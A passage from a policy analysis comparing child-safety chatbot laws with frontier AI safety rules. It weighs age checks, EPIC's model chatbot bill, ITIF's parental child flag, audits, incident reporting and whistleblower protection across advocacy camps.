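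That depends on what the auditor looks for. An auditor who spends a month posing as a lonely 14-year-old won't learn whether the model can help someone grow a virus, because testing for that takes biologists. Child-safety laws don't necessarily create a regulator that could handle both subjects either. California passed its chatbot law, SB 243, and its frontier AI law, SB 53, within weeks of each other, but companies report to a different office under each. Under SB 243, according to Ambrose, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Under SB 53, frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Each office suits its own subject but won't gain much experience with the other's.

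Some of the benefit could still carry over. Once a legislature has required outside testing of chatbots, it will probably find it easier to require more, and there will be firms that do such testing. But Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he would ideally have federal transparency and auditing rules for frontier companies, with risks to children as one part of them. He worries that a patchwork of laws for different risks will place conflicting demands on companies.

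Another argument for the alliance is that child-safety campaigners have won limits on AI that companies actually enforce. Companies often filter generated images more strictly than text. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* recounts that Character.AI announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats from late November 2025, after a bereaved mother had sued it for wrongful death. But campaigners were not the only pressure on these companies. Possessing CSAM is a crime, so companies have reason to filter images even without a campaign, and Character.AI faced a lawsuit. AI safety groups can't easily copy either kind of pressure, because nobody can sue over an attack that hasn't happened. The limits also don't make a model any less able to help with a weapon.

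### The case against rules only for children

In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht welcomes the public attention but thinks legislators would waste it on age limits and special modes for children. Children get round age limits by lying, changing accounts or badgering their parents. Children shut out of mainstream services may go to others with fewer safeguards. Companies may neglect a separate children's product, as he thinks happened with YouTube Kids, and parents may supervise its use less closely because the label reassures them. Once such a law exists, a company can respond to the next child's death by saying the system worked and the child or the parents got round it.

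Leicht goes too far when he writes that age limits "really work nowhere". In the Australian survey, about three in ten parents whose children had held social media accounts said within months that the children no longer had them. His worry that minors will move to worse services is more plausible for chatbots, since a teenager can choose among hundreds of companion apps. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, a paper from New York University's research centre CSMaP, says minors may do this if they think the restricted product is inferior.

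Public Knowledge is more hopeful about giving under-18s a chatbot with the harmful features removed, which it prefers to shutting them out. But it shares Leicht's larger complaint, arguing that the first GUARD Act would let companies operate freely as long as they kept children away, without having to make their products safer for anyone else. That argument is a little overstated, because the bill would also have required regular reminders to all users that a chatbot isn't human, and its ban on chatbots that induce suicide covered adults too.

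Leicht also predicted that companies would support narrow child-safety rules to deflect pressure for broader ones. This prediction has proved partly right. McQue reported in September 2026 that Google was helping to write chatbot safety laws while pushing for loopholes. However, NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, opposed an Illinois bill on AI companions, objecting that its definitions were broad and that it would expose companies to lawsuits. Companies seem to accept narrow rules mainly when the rules don't affect their important products.

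His own remedy is what he calls regulatory markets. Legislators would decide what safety they want, and government-licensed private regulators would work out how to get it. He thinks this would adapt better than a statute written around today's chatbots, and he warns against tests that companies can learn to pass without making anything safer. But a private regulator competing for companies' business has a reason to go easy on them, so the system would depend heavily on the government's willingness to revoke licences. Leicht also recommends the approach more for near-term harms than for long-term risks, so AI safety groups would need something else for the dangers they care about most.

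### Political attention and privacy allies

A law for children could satisfy the public before legislators address other issues. In the privacy debate, Brookings' *Congress should make children’s privacy the on-ramp to a national privacy law* (2026) says a children's law might settle some of the disputes that have blocked a general law, or it might reduce the urgency of passing one. The history supports the second possibility, since Congress passed a children's online privacy law in 1998 and still hasn't passed a general one.

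AI has gone differently so far. California and New York have each passed both a chatbot law and a frontier law, and members of Congress put forward three frontier proposals after the House passed the KIDS Act. Child safety doesn't seem to have prompted those proposals, though. When Sara Jacobs announced one of them, she talked about models that hack other companies. The two subjects seem to have mostly moved separately, which is mild evidence against both the hope that child-safety laws lead to frontier laws and the fear that they crowd them out.

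The risk of losing privacy allies lies mainly in the future. Weiss called age assurance "the linchpin to most regulatory issues when it comes to kids". If he is right, an AI safety group that keeps backing child-protection bills will eventually have to back age checks. EFF, the ACLU and Fight for the Future would object, but they already keep their distance from the coalition. They didn't sign its letter after the July 2025 Senate vote, even though the letter left out age checks. Public Knowledge, which opposes most age limits outside pornography, did sign the September 2026 letter on frontier AI, as did Common Sense Media.

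Encode and ARI have already taken some of this risk by endorsing the CHATBOT Act. EFF expects that bill, like the KIDS Act, to make companies check ages, even though the bill expressly does not require it. A group that endorsed the GUARD Act, which does require age checks, would find it much harder to tell privacy groups that it had no position on age checks.

### The charge that children are a cover

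Criticism from the political right is harsher. Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, an openly partisan article from March 2026, accuses AI safety groups of using children to pass rules for AI companies in Republican states. Its main example is Utah's HB 286. The article reports that Encode gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign on 14 January, five days before he introduced the bill, and that the Secure AI Project commissioned polling and hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby. It blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied AI safety with many of its donors and staff.

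Much of this describes ordinary lobbying. Five days is too short to draft a bill of that kind, so the donation probably didn't produce the bill, though the donation may well have been meant to help a friendly sponsor. The article's account of the funding is also weak. It traces Encode's money through the Future of Life Institute to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, but the institute's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The Secure AI Project is more directly linked to Moskovitz, since its chief executive spent seven years at his main grant-making organisation.

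The Dossier calls the child-safety framing "mere window dressing", but the text of HB 286 contradicts this. The bill would have required a separate child protection plan, which California's SB 53 does not, and would have protected employees who reported dangers to minors. The Dossier is right, though, that only the largest frontier developers would have needed a plan of either kind. Someone who started from the danger of companion apps would therefore have written a different bill.

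Encode and the Secure AI Project did not hide their part in HB 286, since both praised it in the launch announcement, though legislators can't learn who funds a group from its name alone. Encode's record is a better answer, because the group was already calling for stronger chatbot safeguards in 2024, after Sewell Setzer's death.

A milder version of the charge is fair. ARI ran advertisements about children that left out the bill's safety merits, and a voter persuaded by them hasn't agreed to anything about frontier models. Opponents can use this against the movement behind the money, which is already under attack. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that leading voices in the Trump administration had made effective altruism a target in September 2026. Critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according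 to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). AI safety groups could answer much of the accusation by stating both aims, and naming their funders, at the start.

### EPIC's model bill: rules for every user

The most developed attempt at common terms is a model chatbot bill that EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay released in January 2026 for legislators to copy. EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) reports support from more than 70 organisations, including the Alliance for Secure AI, which it describes as an AI safety group. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) also lists the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Young People's Alliance as endorsers of the June version.

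Under that version, a company could not sell chats or use them to target advertising. It would need adults' consent to train on their chats and could not train on minors' chats at all. It would have to assess its chatbot for the risk of death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use, and publish information about the results at least quarterly. If the chatbot injured a user, the company would be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care.

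Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version in July. *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026) lists endorsements from Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies, the Alliance for Secure AI and EPIC. Groups from all three camps have therefore endorsed the same bill, which is better evidence of common ground than a general statement of shared values. EFF, the ACLU and Encode appear on neither list of endorsers, though that doesn't mean they oppose the bill.

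The design rules would require a company to disable features that create an unreasonable risk of these harms, but only for users it knows, or should know, are under 18. Reason Foundation criticises almost the same wording in the CHATBOT Act because it encourages companies to collect more data about all users. The federal bill strengthens that incentive with damages of at least $50,000 for leaving a harmful feature on for a minor, and at least $250,000 if one of the gravest harms results. A company could avoid having to work out users' ages by removing the feature for everyone, but it might not want to if adults like it.

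The federal text has a larger problem, which the sponsors' summary omits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) would forbid companies to process a user's chat log without a parent's consent if they know or should know the user is under 18. A chatbot can't reply without processing what the user has typed. Read literally, the bill would require anyone under 18 to get a parent's permission before using one, a rule like the one EFF opposes in the CHATBOT Act, and companies would have to find out who the parents are. The model bill lets each state choose between 13 and 18 as the age threshold for this rule. Choosing 13 would keep the rule close to existing federal law and avoid most of the conflict.

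The federal bill's warrant clause only stops the government from compelling access to chats without a warrant, although EPIC (2026) says it stops companies from giving the police that access. Under the bill, OpenAI could still have volunteered the Brazilian farmer's messages. This limit may help the bill pass, because after Tumbler Ridge few legislators would vote to forbid companies from warning the police.

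Technology companies are the main opponents. NetChoice (2026), testifying against a chatbot liability bill in Illinois, argued that an AI system's output can't be fully predicted, unlike the behavior of a defective brake pad. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed a similar bill in Maryland, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026). Public Knowledge has made a more sympathetic objection to a different liability bill, arguing that small teams that publish open models can't control what others do with them and can't afford the lawsuits. That objection also applies to the model bill, which covers anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot, even if they never deal with the user.

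The bill would do little about catastrophic harm, because companies would have to assess only harms to the user. They would have to consider whether a chatbot could talk a man into killing himself, but not whether it could help him kill other people by poisoning a reservoir. The Alliance for Secure AI would get a law that requires companies to test and publish, but not to test for the harms that most worry AI safety groups.

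Some child-protection advocates also want more. The rival *Model Legislation* from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, would use age verification to keep minors off AI companions entirely. The two approaches are compatible in principle. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation supports both the GUARD Act and the model bill, though EPIC could hardly do the same.

### A voluntary child flag

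The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) proposes a way to protect children without asking adults anything. Its paper *Establish a Child Flag System for Age-Restricted Content* (2024) recommends that operating systems let parents mark an account as a child's, either when they set up the device or later. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block flagged accounts. They would treat everyone else as an adult. California's AB 1043, by contrast, requires the device to ask for every user's age and pass on an age bracket.

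ITIF has a potential conflict of interest, as *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft among those who gave it more than $10,000 in the past financial year. The flag would save chatbot companies the cost of checking ages and let them keep adults who dislike the checks. But it would not entirely suit the donors, since Apple, Google and Microsoft would have to build it.

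In the earlier example, the age estimator missed 50,000 of a chatbot's million minors and stopped 720,000 adults. The flag would stop no adults, but it depends on parents to set it. About 47% of parents in one survey made full use of the parental controls on their children's phones. If the same share set the flag, the chatbot would miss 530,000 minors. Whether the flag is the better choice depends on what it restricts, since it might be enough for swearing but hardly for a companion that plays out sexual scenes with a 12-year-old.

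Civil-liberties groups have the least to object to, since a flag set by parents reveals nothing about adults. But ITIF pairs the flag with an exception to children's privacy law that some of these groups may dislike. Under the exception, a general-audience website that learned of a child through the flag would not need a parent's consent to collect information through common features such as feedback forms and customer-service chatbots. Without it, every such site would face new duties as soon as a flagged child arrived. AI safety groups have no stake in the matter, and the flag would do nothing about catastrophic risk.

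The objections come from child-protection advocates who want a backstop for children whose parents do nothing. EPPC (2025) would also start with a signal from the device, but would have AI companions and pornography sites verify age themselves when no signal arrives or when a user seems to be the wrong age. ICMEC, an international organisation for missing and exploited children, wants the operating system to verify age once. Either system would cover more of these children, but would also bring back the checks on adults that the flag was designed to avoid.

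The flag also doesn't settle how a chatbot should treat a flagged user. *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (2026), from KGI, a Georgetown University institute, separates assessing a user's age, telling the service and applying the right protections. The flag helps with the first two. A pornography site can refuse a flagged child, but a general chatbot can discuss algebra and sex in the same conversation. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, notes that blocking whole apps works badly when they mix restricted and unrestricted material. Legislators would still have to decide what a flagged 15-year-old may discuss with a chatbot, which is most of the old argument over KOSA.

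### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

All three camps support independent audits. Common Sense Media wanted them in AB 1064, AI safety groups want them for frontier models, and Public Knowledge asked for them in the September letter it signed. Audits don't have to reduce users' privacy. Common Sense Media's testers checked ChatGPT's alerts for parents by opening new accounts and posing as teenagers, so they didn't need to read anyone's conversations.

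Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects to proposals that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. It compares them with the experts who, in its view, built a censorship industry around social media. Much of its case concerns the evaluators' past jobs and politics, which are a poor guide to the quality of their tests. Its worry about censorship is still sensible, because people of any party can agree on whether a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, but not on whether it gave a teenager bad advice about gender. Civil-liberties groups would find an audit for a short list of specific harms easier to accept than one for "harmful" content. However, no audit can determine what people will do with a model they have downloaded.

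Incident reports are a little more delicate, because a detailed report about a child is itself a sensitive record. Reporting only the number of incidents avoids this problem, and Ambrose, who opposes age checks and bans, approves of crisis-referral rules like California's. In the worst cases a regulator needs to know what happened, and the company could send an account with the names removed. The White House opposed HB 286, which would have required such reports, but didn't say whether it objected to the reports themselves. Companies couldn't report conversations with models running on home computers, because they never see them.

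Whistleblower protection has drawn the broadest agreement. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation and Access Now both signed the 2025 letter asking for it. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose a catastrophic danger, and a legislature could extend the same protection to someone who learns that a chatbot is encouraging children to starve themselves. An employee can usually show a regulator the problem with internal test results, without handing over users' chats. Such a law would help least with the smallest companion apps, where the founders may be the only people who know about the problem.

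### Separate bills

Legislators could also let each camp pursue its own law. ITIF's *AI and Kids' Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) argued for this in response to Senator Blackburn's draft framework of March 2026. The draft combined KOSA with an end to Section 230, a ban on AI companions for minors and age verification for every chatbot. ITIF argued, as it later did about the White House trade, that packaging unrelated proposals makes it harder to debate any of them properly. It opposes several of those proposals, but its point about packaging would hold even for someone who supported them.

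With separate bills, Encode could support audits of frontier models without taking a position on age checks, and EFF could fight age checks without opposing audits. Senator Schiff has already divided the subjects this way. The people who object want to use one subject to advance the other. Leicht fears that a child-only law would end the discussion, while Brundage fears gaps between laws written for different risks. AI safety groups would also have to pass a frontier bill with less help from bereaved parents.

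Negotiators could still strike a bad bargain with separate bills by trading one for another, as the White House proposed to do with KOSA and preemption. Daniel Cochrane's condition, that a bill may displace state laws only on subjects where it provides protections, would help prevent this. Separate bills would also leave gaps. The altered image generators that offenders use to make abuse images fall outside most chatbot bills and all the frontier bills, so covering them would take a third kind of bill.
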